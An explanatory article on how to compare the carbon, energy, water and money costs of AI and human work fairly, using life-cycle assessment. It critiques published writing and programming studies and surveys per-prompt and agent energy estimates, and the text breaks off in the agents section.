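# How to fairly compare the resource costs of AI labor and human labor

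## What does a fair comparison have to measure?

Comparisons of AI labor and human labor measure the resources that an AI model and a person each use to do the same work. These may be electricity, water or money, but analysts most often compare greenhouse gas emissions, expressed as carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), a common unit for the warming effect of different gases. Published results disagree sharply. In *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) estimated that an AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less than a human writer per page. Jahangirova, Mousavi and Zie (2025) found that programming with a language model produced dozens of times more emissions than programming without one.

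Recent papers still repeat both claims. *LLM Harms* (2025) repeats that a model on a low-carbon grid can emit two orders of magnitude less per document than a human writer, while *(How) Do Large Language Models Understand High-Level Message Sequence Charts?* (2026) repeats that language models emit an order of magnitude more than manual work. Writing a page and writing a program are different jobs, so the ratios need not match, but a good part of the more than thousandfold gap between them comes from what each study counted as human emissions. Tomlinson and colleagues counted a share of everything the writer emits in a year, whereas Jahangirova and colleagues counted only the electricity used by the unaided programmer's laptop.

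### Four stages and a load of dishes

Life-cycle assessment (LCA) is a standardized method for adding up the environmental burdens of a product or service from raw materials to disposal. Its framework is ISO 14040, *Environmental management* (2006), which ISO confirmed in 2022. The standard divides an assessment into goal and scope, inventory, impact assessment, and interpretation.

Dishwashing is a convenient example because here too either a person or a machine can do the work. Porras, Keoleian and colleagues (2020) assessed both methods for American households in *A guide to household manual and machine dishwashing*, with funding from the appliance maker Whirlpool.

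The analyst first sets the goal and scope. The main decision at this stage is the functional unit, which is the quantity and quality of service to which the analyst scales all burdens. Porras and colleagues chose a full load of normally soiled dishes, eight place settings, washed 215 times a year for ten years. The unit is clean dishes rather than hours because an hour at the sink and an hour of machine time are not comparable. ISO 14040 gives a similar example with paper towels and hot-air dryers, where the unit is a number of pairs of dried hands. The analyst then works out how much paper or hot air is needed to dry that many pairs.

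The unit of comparison should specify quality as well as quantity. *Environmental News no. 70* (2004), a guideline from Denmark's environment agency, requires the unit to describe the properties a product must have to replace another. Porras and colleagues checked quality by having graders score the dishes, and the machines and almost all the hand washers passed the official cleaning standard. Tomlinson and colleagues assumed that the AI's page was good enough for its purpose.

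The scope also sets the system boundary, which defines the processes the analyst counts. In the dishwashing study, the boundary ran from the machine's steel and plastic to its recycling. It left out the manufacture of the sink and the water heater because both methods use them.

In the inventory stage, the analyst collects physical quantities. For example, researchers recorded water, temperature, soap and time as forty people from a Whirlpool campus loaded a machine and then washed a test load by hand, each as they would at home. The sample was small and came from an unusual employer, but earlier studies gave similar figures.

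Inventories often include things that serve several purposes, and these need allocation, a rule for dividing a shared burden among those purposes. For a server that runs many programs, Ligozat, Bugeau and colleagues (2021), in *Unraveling the Hidden Environmental Impacts of AI Solutions for Environment*, suggest dividing the burden of its manufacture among them according to running time, and its idle power equally among the programs running at once. Other rules, such as dividing a data center's burden by the economic value of its services, give different shares. A worker's home is a harder case because its heating serves the work, the worker's evenings and perhaps children.

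Impact assessment converts the inventory into effects by multiplying each kilowatt-hour and each unit of gas by a conversion factor, then adding the products to get kilograms of CO2e. Interpretation then tests how much the result depends on the choices behind it. Here the choice of washing habits mattered a lot. With typical habits the machine emitted less than half as much as hand washing, but with recommended habits for both methods, hand washing emitted less.

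### Past burdens and future changes

The burdens of making and disposing of equipment are its embodied footprint, and the burdens of running it are its operational footprint. Manufacturing accounted for about 12% of one dishwasher's emissions, but the share can be much larger for computers. Ligozat and colleagues cite a French data center where production caused around 40% of the equipment's emissions.

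Whether a comparison should include the embodied part depends on its purpose. An attributional assessment assigns to a product its share of existing burdens. A consequential assessment estimates how total burdens change because of a decision. An annex to ISO 14040 describes the first as typically an account of a product's history and the second as a study of possible future changes. According to *Comparison of the requirements of the GHG Protocol Product Life Cycle Standard* (Weidema, 2022), an activity counts in a consequential assessment to the extent that it is expected to change when demand for the functional unit changes.

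If a household already owns a dishwasher, an attributional account assigns tonight's load a small share of the machine's steel. A consequential account leaves the steel out, because washing by hand tonight wouldn't change how much was used to make the machine. The choice of account hardly matters for dishwashers. Porras and colleagues calculated that switching from typical hand washing to careful machine use saves 65% if the machine's production is included and 70% if it isn't. The choice can matter a great deal for people, because much of what a worker emits continues whether or not the worker does a particular task.

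### Energy, carbon, water and money

*Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues) compares models with human labor on energy, carbon, water and cost. The same two options can rank differently depending on the measure.

Energy is the measure closest to what a meter reads. Carbon also depends on how the electricity was generated. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a framework for corporate accounting, carbon intensity varies more than fivefold between regions of the U.S. grid. A job can therefore use less energy than the one it is compared with and still emit more carbon.

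Water is harder to compare because using it is different from consuming it. In the dishwashing study, hand washing used about twice as much water as the machine. But the machine was responsible for about eight times as much "blue water" consumption (water that leaves its watershed for good), mostly from generating its electricity. Either method can therefore look better on "water use," depending on which is measured.

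Unlike the physical measures, money can include the value of a person's time. A dishwasher costs more than hand washing over ten years if time is left out, but it pays for itself within a year when the time saved is valued at the average American hourly income.

*Towards Green AI* (Clemm and Wimalawarne, 2024) explains that a carbon footprint is a life cycle assessment with a single impact category. Combining several categories into one score requires weighting them, and ISO 14040 states that there is no scientific basis for such a score, because the weights are value choices.

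### The two formulas

For the AI side, Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a formula for the footprint of one use of a model. It adds the burden of inference (running the trained model to produce an output), a share of the hardware's embodied footprint, and a share of the burden of creating the model. A comparison with human labor needs two additions. Models sometimes need several attempts, and somebody usually writes the prompt and checks the result. The AI footprint *A* for one functional unit is then:

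*A* = *n* × [ *i* + (*t* / *L*) × *E* + (*X* + *T*) / *N* ] + *h* × (*f* + *q*)

The human footprint *P* for the same unit is shorter:

*P* = *H* × (*f* + *q*)

| Term | Meaning | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | Model runs needed for one accepted result, failures included | When an AI and a person have done the same job |
| *i* | Burden of one inference | How much current models use for different kinds of work |
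| (*t* / *L*) × *E* | Embodied footprint of the hardware (*E*), times the running time (*t*) as a fraction of its lifespan (*L*) | How to divide chips among many users |
| (*X* + *T*) / *N* | Amortized training: experiments (*X*) and training (*T*), divided by the model's lifetime number of uses (*N*) | Whether to weigh it against a person's schooling and upbringing |
| *H*, *h* | Hours a person works without the model (*H*) and with it (*h*) | What happens to the hours saved |
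| *f* | Footprint charged to each hour of a person's time | How much of a worker's life belongs to the work |
| *q* | Footprint of the person's own equipment per hour | Whether to count its manufacture as well as its electricity |

The same structure works for energy, water or money, as long as every term uses the same unit. Whether money is the best measure is a separate dispute.

Some of these terms are hard to fill in. *X* is easy to overlook because developers who publish a training footprint usually report only the final run. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, used the logs of a speech model called Moshi and found that the final training runs took less than 4% of the computing used to develop it. *N* is even harder to fill in because developers treat it as confidential. In a worked example in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI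 Use*, training makes up 32% to 56% of a company's AI footprint, depending on the assumed lifetime use of the model. As *N* grows, the training term shrinks toward zero, so heavily used models look better per task than rarely used ones.

The same framework reports emissions per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A company can use this figure to add up the emissions from its AI use, but it can't be compared directly with human work, which isn't measured in tokens. A million tokens may contain a finished report or only failed drafts, so the comparison needs the factor *n* to convert between tokens and finished work.

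Putting the two formulas together shows when the AI route has the smaller footprint:

*n* × [ *i* + (*t* / *L*) × *E* + (*X* + *T*) / *N* ] < (*H* − *h*) × (*f* + *q*)

The model's own burden has to be smaller than the burden charged to the hours it saves, so the result depends heavily on *f*. Suppose a model emits 100 grams of CO2e doing a job and saves an hour of work with no human help. Tomlinson and colleagues put a laptop's emissions at about 33 grams an hour and an American's whole-life hourly footprint (total annual emissions divided by the hours in a year) at about 1,700 grams. If the analyst counts only the laptop's emissions for the worker, the AI emits about three times as much as the person. If the analyst adds the whole-life footprint, the same model doing the same job emits about one-seventeenth as much as the person.

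Because *A* includes the human time *h*, the human-to-AI ratio, *P* / *A*, can never exceed *H* / *h*. If a page takes fifty minutes to write alone and one minute to prompt, the ratio cannot exceed fifty, however efficient the chips become. Ratios in the hundreds therefore nearly always mean that the comparison omits prompting time or that one prompt replaced many hours of work. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that about a minute of an American's prompting and waiting has about fifteen times the footprint of the AI system, but their headline ratios exclude it.

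### Symmetry and its limits

An analyst who counts a category of burden on one side of a comparison must count it on the other side too, or leave it out of both. Under this symmetry rule, *f* and *q* appear in both formulas, because a person prompting a model needs food and a laptop just as a person writing unaided does. Counting the manufacture of the model's chips but only the electricity for the writer's laptop breaks the rule. So does comparing the burden of a person's whole life with that of a model's electricity alone.

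Leaving something out of both sides of a comparison preserves the difference between them only if the omitted amounts are equal. The sink and the water heater roughly meet that condition, but revision may not. Tomlinson and colleagues left revision out because human and AI drafts both need it. If AI drafts take longer to fix, though, the omission favors the AI. Even an equal omission distorts the ratio. Suppose two methods emit 12 and 11 kilograms, and 10 kilograms of each come from something they share. Dropping the shared part leaves the difference at one kilogram but raises the ratio from about 1.1 to 2.

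The rule also gives no way to decide which things correspond. Tomlinson and colleagues excluded the engineers who built the AI, reasoning that they had also excluded the writer's parents. That boundary is symmetrical in form, but someone who thinks engineers correspond to teachers, or to nobody, could draw a different boundary that is equally symmetrical.

A symmetrical comparison can still be useless for a decision if it counts resources that the decision doesn't affect. Suppose a writer is deciding whether to give one page to a chatbot. An analyst could count the model's training on one side and the writer's home heating on the other, but neither figure depends on the choice, because the training is already done and the home would be heated anyway. The relevant quantity on the human side is the avoidable footprint, the part that disappears if the worker does not do the task. A company deciding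 whether to train a new model does have to count the training, and an employer deciding whether to open another office has to count the office and the commuting. Under ISO 14040, the scope of an assessment should be the products and processes that the decision affects.

Decisions about using AI also change how much work gets done. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that lower resource use per task does not guarantee lower total consumption, and recommends checking environmental claims against absolute outcomes and a stated counterfactual. In the chatbot example, the counterfactual might be that the writer spends an hour at the keyboard or never writes the page. If the page would never have been written, all of the chatbot's emissions are extra.

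## Why do published studies reach opposite answers?

Three studies show how much a comparison's result can depend on the choices researchers make. Studies by Tomlinson and colleagues and by Ren and colleagues found that AI emits less than a human writer, while Jahangirova and colleagues found that AI emits more than a human programmer. All the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the ratios are a poor guide to current AI. The methods still matter because later papers make similar choices.

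The two studies that favor AI are not independent of each other: Tomlinson, Black and Torrance are authors of both.

### A page at 300 words an hour

Tomlinson and colleagues first posted their analysis in March 2023, and a journal published it in February 2024. Their functional unit was a 250-word page. They assumed a writing speed of 300 words an hour, which a magazine article gave as Mark Twain's output and as typical of authors. At that speed, a page takes about 50 minutes. An average American emits about 15 metric tons of CO2e a year, or about 1,400 grams in 50 minutes. The same calculation for an Indian resident, at 1.9 tons a year, gives about 180 grams.

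For AI, they added inference and training. The inference figure for ChatGPT came from an informal online estimate of 3.82 tons a day for 10 million queries, or 0.38 grams per query. For training, they took a published estimate of 552 tons for GPT-3, the model underlying ChatGPT, and assumed that OpenAI repeated the whole training run every month. Spread over 300 million queries, that adds 1.84 grams, for a total of about 2.2 grams per query. They counted one query as one page. For BLOOM, an open model with better documentation, the total was 1.6 grams, nearly all from inference.

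More than four-fifths of ChatGPT's figure depends on a guess about how often OpenAI retrains. If OpenAI retrained once a year and the number of queries stayed the same, the total would fall to about half a gram. This guess works against the AI, but the comparison also assigns the writer a share of an American's total emissions, which heavily favors the AI.

Tomlinson and colleagues reported that ChatGPT emits 1,100 times less per page than an American and 130 times less than an Indian. Their own inputs give smaller ratios of about 640 for the American (1,400 / 2.2) and 80 for the Indian (180 / 2.2). The ratios for BLOOM are too high by a similar factor. Both AI systems still emit less than the human writers after correcting the error, but the published inputs support a range of roughly 80 to 900 times less, rather than the 130 to 1,500 that people quote.

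Their comparison of illustrations used weaker evidence. They divided the average price of a commissioned illustration ($200) by an average hourly rate ($62.50) to estimate that an illustrator takes 3.2 hours, which gave emissions of about 5,500 grams for an American and 690 for an Indian. They assumed that DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, emits the same 2.2 grams per query as ChatGPT. For Midjourney, another image generator, they relied on an interview in which its chief executive guessed that an image takes 5, 10 or 50 thousand trillion operations. They took the highest number, calculated that a data center chip would need 40 seconds, and arrived at 1.9 grams. Unlike the DALL-E 2 figure, this one excludes emissions from training.

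The resulting ratios range from 310 to 2,900. They follow from the inputs, but dividing a price by a wage doesn't account for whether the client would accept the AI's picture, or how many pictures it would take to get one the client liked.

Tomlinson and colleagues left out prompting time, revision, and the AI's engineers, as well as job losses, legal disputes over training data, and rebound effects. They called the AI's cost "effectively infinite" for an original, heavily referenced article on a niche scientific topic, because no amount of computing would have produced one at the time.

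### Four measures for a longer page

Ren and colleagues aimed for a more cautious comparison. They doubled the page to 500 words but kept the same writing speed, so their writer needs 100 minutes per page. Their main model was Llama-3-70B, a mid-sized open model from Meta.

One study started with a published estimate of 0.008 kilowatt-hours for the chips to generate a fairly long answer. It raised this to 0.010 for a full page, then added the rest of the server and the data center's cooling to reach about 0.02 kilowatt-hours. On the average American grid, this emits 7.6 grams of carbon dioxide. The study doubled that to 15 grams to cover manufacturing the hardware, and argued that the doubling also leaves room for a share of the emissions from training. It gave no separate figure for training and, to match, left out the human writer's education.

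For the writer, they took 100 minutes' worth of an average resident's footprint, but a narrower one than in the earlier study.

| Measure | American writer | Llama-3-70B | Human-to-AI ratio, US | Human-to-AI ratio, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.85 kWh | 0.020 kWh | 44 | 3.4 |
| Carbon | 800 g | 15 g | 53 | 13 |
| Water | 5.7 L | 0.14 L | 40 | 9.1 |
| Cost | $12.08 | $0.08 | 150 | 16 |

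With Gemma-2B-it, a Google model small enough to run on a phone, the ratios rose to between 1,200 and 4,400 in the United States and between 130 and 1,100 in India. Ren and colleagues did not assess whether either model's page was as good as the writer's. This omission matters more for Gemma, which used about 1% of the electricity that Llama did.

The system boundary changes from row to row. The energy row counts only the electricity that Americans use at home. The carbon row counts per-person emissions from all the country's power plants, including those that supply offices and factories. If the carbon row covered only home electricity, the writer's 0.85 kilowatt-hours would emit about 330 grams, and the ratio would fall from 53 to about 22. India's ratio would fall from 13 to about 3.

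Because Llama is free to download, Ren and colleagues based the cost row on the price of GPT-4-32k, OpenAI's most expensive option at the time, and compared it with the American minimum wage. Both choices make the AI look worse than it might. The upper end of the headline range of 40 to 150 "for Llama" comes from this GPT-4-32k comparison. The physical measures for Llama itself run from 40 to 53.

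They also offered an alternative energy ratio of about 860, which they did not use in their headline. To get it, they replaced the writer's home electricity with a per-person share of all primary energy used in the United States, about 88,200 kilowatt-hours a year. Primary energy is the energy in fuels and other sources before conversion into electricity or motion, so it includes the heat that power plants and engines waste. The AI's 0.02 kilowatt-hours is electricity, so it leaves out that waste. The mismatch is easy to miss because both figures are in kilowatt-hours.

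An analyst could correct the ratio by converting the AI's electricity into primary energy as well. If a power plant burns about three units of fuel for each unit of electricity, the AI's page needs about 0.06 kilowatt-hours of primary energy, and the ratio drops from 860 to about 290. Comparing fuel with electricity therefore accounted for two-thirds of the original figure. The ratio is still large because the writer's share now includes freight, steelmaking and the rest of the economy's energy use.

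The Indian results are the least secure. The energy ratio is only 3.4, so a model that used four times as much electricity as Llama-3-70B would use more energy than an Indian writer. Ren and colleagues warned that as models grew, they could use more energy than people, "especially for Indian residents."

### Twelve programming tasks

Jahangirova and colleagues chose work whose results they could check. They took 12 tasks from Codeforces, a website where programmers compete to solve short problems, because such sites have a lot of public data on how people solve them. They then did the same tasks with help from GPT-4 and compared the two approaches on correctness and energy. The AI-assisted approach emitted 20 to 44 times as much as the manual one, with an average of 32.7.

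The manual side of that ratio included only a laptop drawing about 4 watts. At the American grid average that Ren and colleagues used, powering it emits about 1.6 grams of CO2 an hour. The laptop would have to run for almost five hours to use as much electricity as Llama-3-70B needs for one page. With a baseline this low, almost any work in a data center will seem to use a lot of electricity.

The result measures only how much more electricity the computing takes when a programmer uses a model, not what the programmer's labor emits. If the model shortens the job, the ratio also depends on how much of the programmer's time the job takes with and without the model, and counting only a laptop's electricity assigns very little resource use to each hour of that time.

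The same group has since tried to estimate the emissions of its own AI experiments. *(How) Do Large Language Models Understand High-Level Message Sequence Charts?* reports that the available tools were very limited, especially for estimating the emissions of past training and spreading them over individual queries.

### The assumptions side by side

| | Tomlinson and colleagues | Ren and colleagues | Jahangirova and colleagues |
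|---|---|---|---|
| Job | A 250-word page; an illustration | A 500-word page | 12 programming tasks |
| Models | ChatGPT and BLOOM; DALL-E 2 and Midjourney | Llama-3-70B and Gemma-2B-it | GPT-4 |
| Human time | 50 minutes a page; 3.2 hours an illustration | 100 minutes | Taken from public programming data |
| Emissions charged to the person | A share of all the emissions of an average resident | A share of power-plant emissions per resident | A laptop's electricity |
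| Person's computer | Reported separately, at 75 watts | Left out | The whole human side, at about 4 watts |
| Quality of the result | Assumed to be sufficient | Not assessed | Correctness compared |
| Human emissions divided by AI emissions | 130 to 1,500 for text | 53 in the US and 13 in India, with Llama | 0.02 to 0.05 |

Both writing studies find that a human emits more than an AI, but their estimates of the ratio differ by a factor of about 12. For an American, the inputs of Tomlinson and colleagues give a ratio of about 640 with ChatGPT, while Ren and colleagues report 53 with Llama. Two differences, each a factor of about 3.5, explain the whole gap. For half a page of writing, the later study puts the human footprint at 400 grams instead of 1,400, because it counts only electricity, and the AI footprint at 7.6 grams instead of 2.2.

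A similar calculation works roughly for the programming study, though the job is different. The two ratios, 640 and 1/32.7, differ by a factor of about 21,000. An American's whole-life hourly footprint is about 1,700 grams, and a 4-watt laptop emits less than 2 grams an hour, so the choice of which emissions to count as the person's accounts for a factor of about 1,000. The remaining factor of about 20 comes from everything else, including the models, the tasks, the time they take and how each team estimated the AI's electricity. Some of this may be a real difference between programming and prose, but nobody can tell how much from these studies because they differ in too many other ways.

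### Swapping the laptop

Changing one assumption at a time is more informative. Tomlinson and colleagues also calculated that a 75-watt laptop emits 27 grams in the time a person takes to write a page, about 12 times ChatGPT's 2.2 grams. They presented this as a sign that their finding was robust, since it holds even if an analyst ignores the writer and counts only the laptop.

The answer reverses if the writer uses the laptop from the programming study, which draws 4 watts instead of 75. The same 50 minutes of use then emit about 1.4 grams, and ChatGPT's page emits about one and a half times as much as the person's. The page, the writing speed, the power grid and the model are unchanged. The emissions are equal when the laptop draws about 6 watts.

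Neither wattage is a good default. Seventy-five watts is closer to a laptop charger's rating than to what a laptop draws during typing, and 4 watts is low for a laptop with its screen on. A laptop drawing 20 watts would emit about 7 grams in the time it takes a person to write the page, about three times as much as ChatGPT. So a comparison that counts only electricity on the human side could plausibly favor either the human or the AI, depending on the writer's computer.

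Most of ChatGPT's 2.2 grams comes from training, based on a guess that OpenAI repeats it every month, while the laptop's figure excludes manufacturing. If both figures include only the electricity used during operation, ChatGPT emits 0.38 grams, which is less than even the 4-watt laptop.

The swap does not reverse every result. An illustrator's computer running for 3.2 hours at 4 watts emits between 5 and 6 grams, still more than the roughly 2 grams for an AI image. The result for a 500-word page depends more on the computer's wattage. Ren and colleagues left the writer's computer out to avoid double counting, but if only the computer is counted for the human, a 75-watt laptop emits about 49 grams, three times as much as Llama. With a 4-watt laptop, that falls to about 2.6 grams, and Llama emits nearly six times as much.

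If a study counts the writer's whole-life footprint, ChatGPT's emissions could be a hundred times the estimated 2.2 grams and still be well below the writer's 1,400. If it counts only the writer's laptop, small errors in any input can change which side emits less. Better measurements of AI electricity are therefore most useful to analysts who have already chosen a narrow footprint for the person.

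### What the critics said

The dispute became public in 2023, before the journal had accepted the paper, when Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, posted one of its charts. According to VentureBeat, he wrote that generative AI emits "3 to 4 orders of magnitude" less CO2 than doing the work manually "or with the help of a computer." That overstates the paper. Its ratios are about three orders of magnitude for Americans and closer to two for Indians, and none reaches four. In the writing comparison, the difference between AI and a laptop alone is about one order of magnitude.

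Sasha Luccioni, the climate lead at the AI company Hugging Face, raised several objections in the same article, including that an analyst can't attribute the carbon footprint of a person's whole life to their profession. That attribution produces nearly all of the result. Ren and colleagues later defended it by arguing that an employer rents part of a worker's life.

Luccioni also objected that "you can't compare humans to objects." Taken literally, this would rule out comparing a dishwasher with a person washing dishes by hand. The objection is stronger as a warning about what people might infer from the numbers. AI's lower footprint per page is no reason to think of human writers as a source of emissions to eliminate.

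Another complaint was that OpenAI had not published the data needed for a carbon estimate of its models. Luccioni, whose measurements of BLOOM were used by Tomlinson and colleagues, said that such an estimate requires details of the hardware, the energy it consumes and the source of that energy. This is a fair criticism of the 0.38-gram figure, but because the human figure is a whole-life footprint, the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to change the outcome.

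Such gaps affect comparisons between AI models too. *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment* (2026) argues that reported energy figures aren't comparable unless they share a functional unit and a system boundary. For example, it says OpenAI and Google have each published energy figures without making clear enough what work the figures cover.

In a 2023 UC Irvine article, Tomlinson said that none of the discussion had made the core analysis seem incorrect, and that much depended on what the AI replaces. "If you compare it to a word processor, it's a train wreck," Tomlinson said, but described its role as that of a human collaborator. This is a reasonable account of why the studies disagree, since whether people see a chatbot as a writing tool or a co-author determines what they compare it with. Those who compare it with a person must still decide how much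 of that person's life to count.

After publication, the industrial ecologist Stefan Pauliuk wrote a more technical critique, the International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression about the state-of-the-art*. Pauliuk accepted the direction of the result and expected AI to do much better per unit of text, but objected to the method. Pauliuk considered it good enough for a student's term paper but not for a scientific study.

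Pauliuk's largest objection was again to dividing a person's annual footprint by time. That footprint includes vacation travel, home heating and public services, which are not part of writing a page. Pauliuk would accept the method for food, but for buildings would count only the office space the writer uses. The resulting human footprint would fall between that of the laptop alone and the person's full footprint for the time spent writing.

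Another objection was that one AI page doesn't replace one human page. Because AI text costs so little, people generate many drafts and pick one, whereas the human writing speed comes from long stretches of work that already include corrections. If so, Tomlinson and colleagues counted some revision in the human's time after saying they had left it out for both sides.

How much the extra drafts matter also depends on what the human footprint includes. Ten drafts from ChatGPT would emit 22 grams, which is trivial next to the writer's whole-life footprint of 1,400 grams but nearly as much as the 75-watt laptop emits. Somebody also has to read the drafts. If that takes ten minutes, an American reader's whole-life footprint over that time is about 285 grams, 13 times what the AI emitted writing them.

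Pauliuk also found the hardware inventory incomplete. It includes the processors and the server but not the network switches, cooling equipment or buildings, which an analyst would need to divide among the queries they serve. Ren and colleagues dealt with this problem only crudely, by doubling the operational footprint.

### Comparisons that check the work

Later researchers have paid more attention to whether the AI's work is correct. Most compare models with one another rather than with people, but their methods could supply the AI half of a better comparison.

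One approach is to divide emissions by the number of successes. *Evaluating the Environmental Impact of using SLMs and Prompt Engineering* (2026) measures "Carbon per Correct Answer" for small language models that write code. Prompts that made the models reason through more steps tended to raise emissions faster than accuracy. An analyst who divided emissions by all answers, including wrong ones, would miss the improvement in accuracy, and one who looked only at accuracy would miss the higher emissions.

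*Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same idea to SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex emitted 10.6 times as much per attempt as GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from the same company. But GPT-5.3-codex solved 81.2% of the problems, while GPT-4.1-mini solved only 25%, so GPT-5.3-codex emitted only 3.3 times as much per solved problem.

Even this correction makes the weaker model look better than it is, because the problems it solves are probably the easier ones. Someone who needs a particular bug fixed can't assume that four attempts by a model with a 25% success rate will fix it. If the model can't fix the bug, all four attempts are wasted, and a person or a stronger model still has to do the job.

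*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compares the time and money that AI agents and human workers needed for tasks across several occupations. On tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. The human workers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while agents built with open-source software cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model. Unlike the time figure, these costs cover all the tasks, including those the agents failed, so part of the apparent saving comes from work that nobody could use. A fair comparison would also include the cost of having a person check the agents' results, which the paper acknowledges may be necessary.

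Two studies of office paperwork come closest to a full comparison of emissions. Both come from a partnership between the Polytechnic University of Turin and Tesisquare, a company that sells software for this kind of work and employs some of the authors. *Agentic AI Sustainability Assessment for Supply Chain Document Insights* (Gosmar, Pallotta and Zenezini, 2025) compared manual processing with an AI-assisted process and a more autonomous one, and reported that the two AI processes cut carbon emissions by 90% to 97%.

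Their AI figures are mostly assumptions. For a simple process with one call to Google's Gemini Flash model, they assumed 0.50 watt-hours per document, about twice Google's estimate for an ordinary prompt, because the prompts were complex. However, they left Google's carbon estimate for an ordinary prompt unchanged at 0.03 grams. The error is tiny in absolute terms, but it is another case where the energy and carbon figures describe different things.

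In *MADP*, Gosmar and Zenezini (2026) studied a system that reads invoices and passes doubtful cases to a human reviewer. In a test on 100 documents, a language model working alone extracted every required field correctly from 60%. Adding software to sort and prepare the documents and check the results raised this to 92.5%, and adding human reviewers raised it to 98.5%. A reviewer spent about 45 seconds on a flagged document, compared with about 120 seconds to process an invoice by hand.

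For an office handling 100,000 invoices a year, the study estimated that the system and its reviewers would emit 69% less than manual work. For human labor, it counted the emissions of the office, 3.5 kilograms of CO2e per working day, instead of those from the worker's whole life. Over an eight-hour day, that is about 440 grams an hour, which is far more than a laptop emits but about a quarter of an American's hourly whole-life footprint.

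A 69% reduction means a human-to-AI ratio of about 3, far smaller than the ratios in the writing studies, because people stayed in the process. Gosmar and Zenezini estimated that the system would reduce staff time by about 70%, nearly the same as the reduction in emissions. The remaining workers therefore account for nearly all of the AI route's footprint, and a more efficient model would hardly improve the result. The accuracy test covered a small sample and the emissions figure is a vendor's projection, but one would expect this pattern wherever reviewers are still needed.

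The programming study also left out the energy needed to run the finished software. *Energy-Efficient Code Generation Using Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how much energy AI-written code uses when it runs, describes one study in which the models' code was more efficient than the human baseline in only 11 of 192 cases. In another, at least one small model matched or beat the baseline on 79 of 150 problems, although baselines in this research are not always human-written. A slow program wastes little energy if it runs once on a contest website, but if a program runs millions of times a day, a small difference in efficiency could outweigh all the emissions from the programmer and the model while writing it.

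## How much does a piece of AI work use today?

A single chat prompt uses around 0.3 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, according to figures newer than those in the writing and programming studies. An oven uses about that much in one second. But much professional work now goes to agents, programs in which a model plans a job, runs software, reads the results and continues on its own. One agent job can use more than a thousand times as much electricity as one chat prompt. Published estimates for the same agent work differ by a factor of 25.

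### One chat prompt

The most complete figure comes from Google, where Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, metered the machines that run the Gemini chatbot. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh:

| Part of the system | Electricity per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 Wh |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 Wh |
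| Idle machines kept ready for busy periods and failures | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling and other data center overhead | 0.02 Wh |

Many earlier measurements counted only the AI chips. If Google had done the same and looked only at its most efficient data centers, it would have reported 0.10 Wh. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that the chips' own sensors missed 41% to 45% of the electricity their server used. Google's broader figure still leaves out training, the networks outside the data center and the user's device.

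OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a June 2025 blog post that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh (quoted in Willison, 2025). He didn't say which model this describes, how long the answers were, or whether the figure includes idle machines and cooling. OpenAI's *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025, last updated June 2026) cites an outside estimate of 0.3 Wh and acknowledges that the company hasn't published energy benchmarks for models like GPT-4.

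The outside estimate is from *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* by the research group Epoch AI, which calculated the energy GPT-4o uses to write an answer of about 500 tokens, or 375 words. Epoch AI considered the estimate relatively pessimistic. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), the group's newer guide, puts a 100-word message to a free chatbot at about 0.6 Wh, but this includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

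*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated large open models and estimated a median of 0.31 Wh for answers of about 300 tokens. Half of the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

The agreement among these figures is reassuring, though three of the four come from companies that sell AI. The figures also agree only for short answers from busy servers. A server can generate text for many users at once with little more power than it needs for one. When Luo and colleagues raised the load on their server from 1 to 16 requests a second, the electricity used per token fell by a factor of 3.2. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that widely cited estimates overstate the energy of a query by 4 to 20 times because they leave out this and other efficiencies of large services.

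### Long answers and hidden reasoning

Google's median is a poor guide to how much energy demanding prompts use. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. If one prompt in ten went to a model that used fifty times as much energy as the rest, those prompts would use most of the electricity without changing the median.

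Energy use depends heavily on the length of the answer because the model runs again for each new token. Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before they answer. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu et al., 2026) measured 46 models on seven kinds of task. Problem-solving with reasoning used an average of 4,625 joules (1.3 Wh) per response, 25 times the 184 joules (0.05 Wh) for ordinary conversation. Both figures cover only the AI chips.

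The problem-solving responses were about ten times as long, which explains most of the difference. The rest comes from memory use. Long responses take up more memory, so the chips can work on fewer of them at once, and each token takes more energy. With one model, Qwen 3 32B, the responses were 11 times as long and each token took 2.1 times as much energy, so each response took 23 times as much. Luo and colleagues found almost no increase in energy per token when they turned reasoning on, but their server was handling only one request at a time, so longer responses couldn't reduce that number.

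Longer inputs also increase energy use. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) cites Epoch AI estimates of 2.5 Wh for a query with 10,000 tokens of input and 40 Wh for one with 100,000. Other media can use far more energy than text. In the tests by Chung and colleagues, generating one video took between 7 and 320 Wh.

### Agents

An agent calls the model many times during a task, and each time it sends the whole conversation so far, including the files it has opened and the output of the programs it has run. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites another team's measurements of eight models, in which agent tasks used about 1,000 times as many tokens as chat, and token use varied by a factor of up to 30 between runs of the same task.

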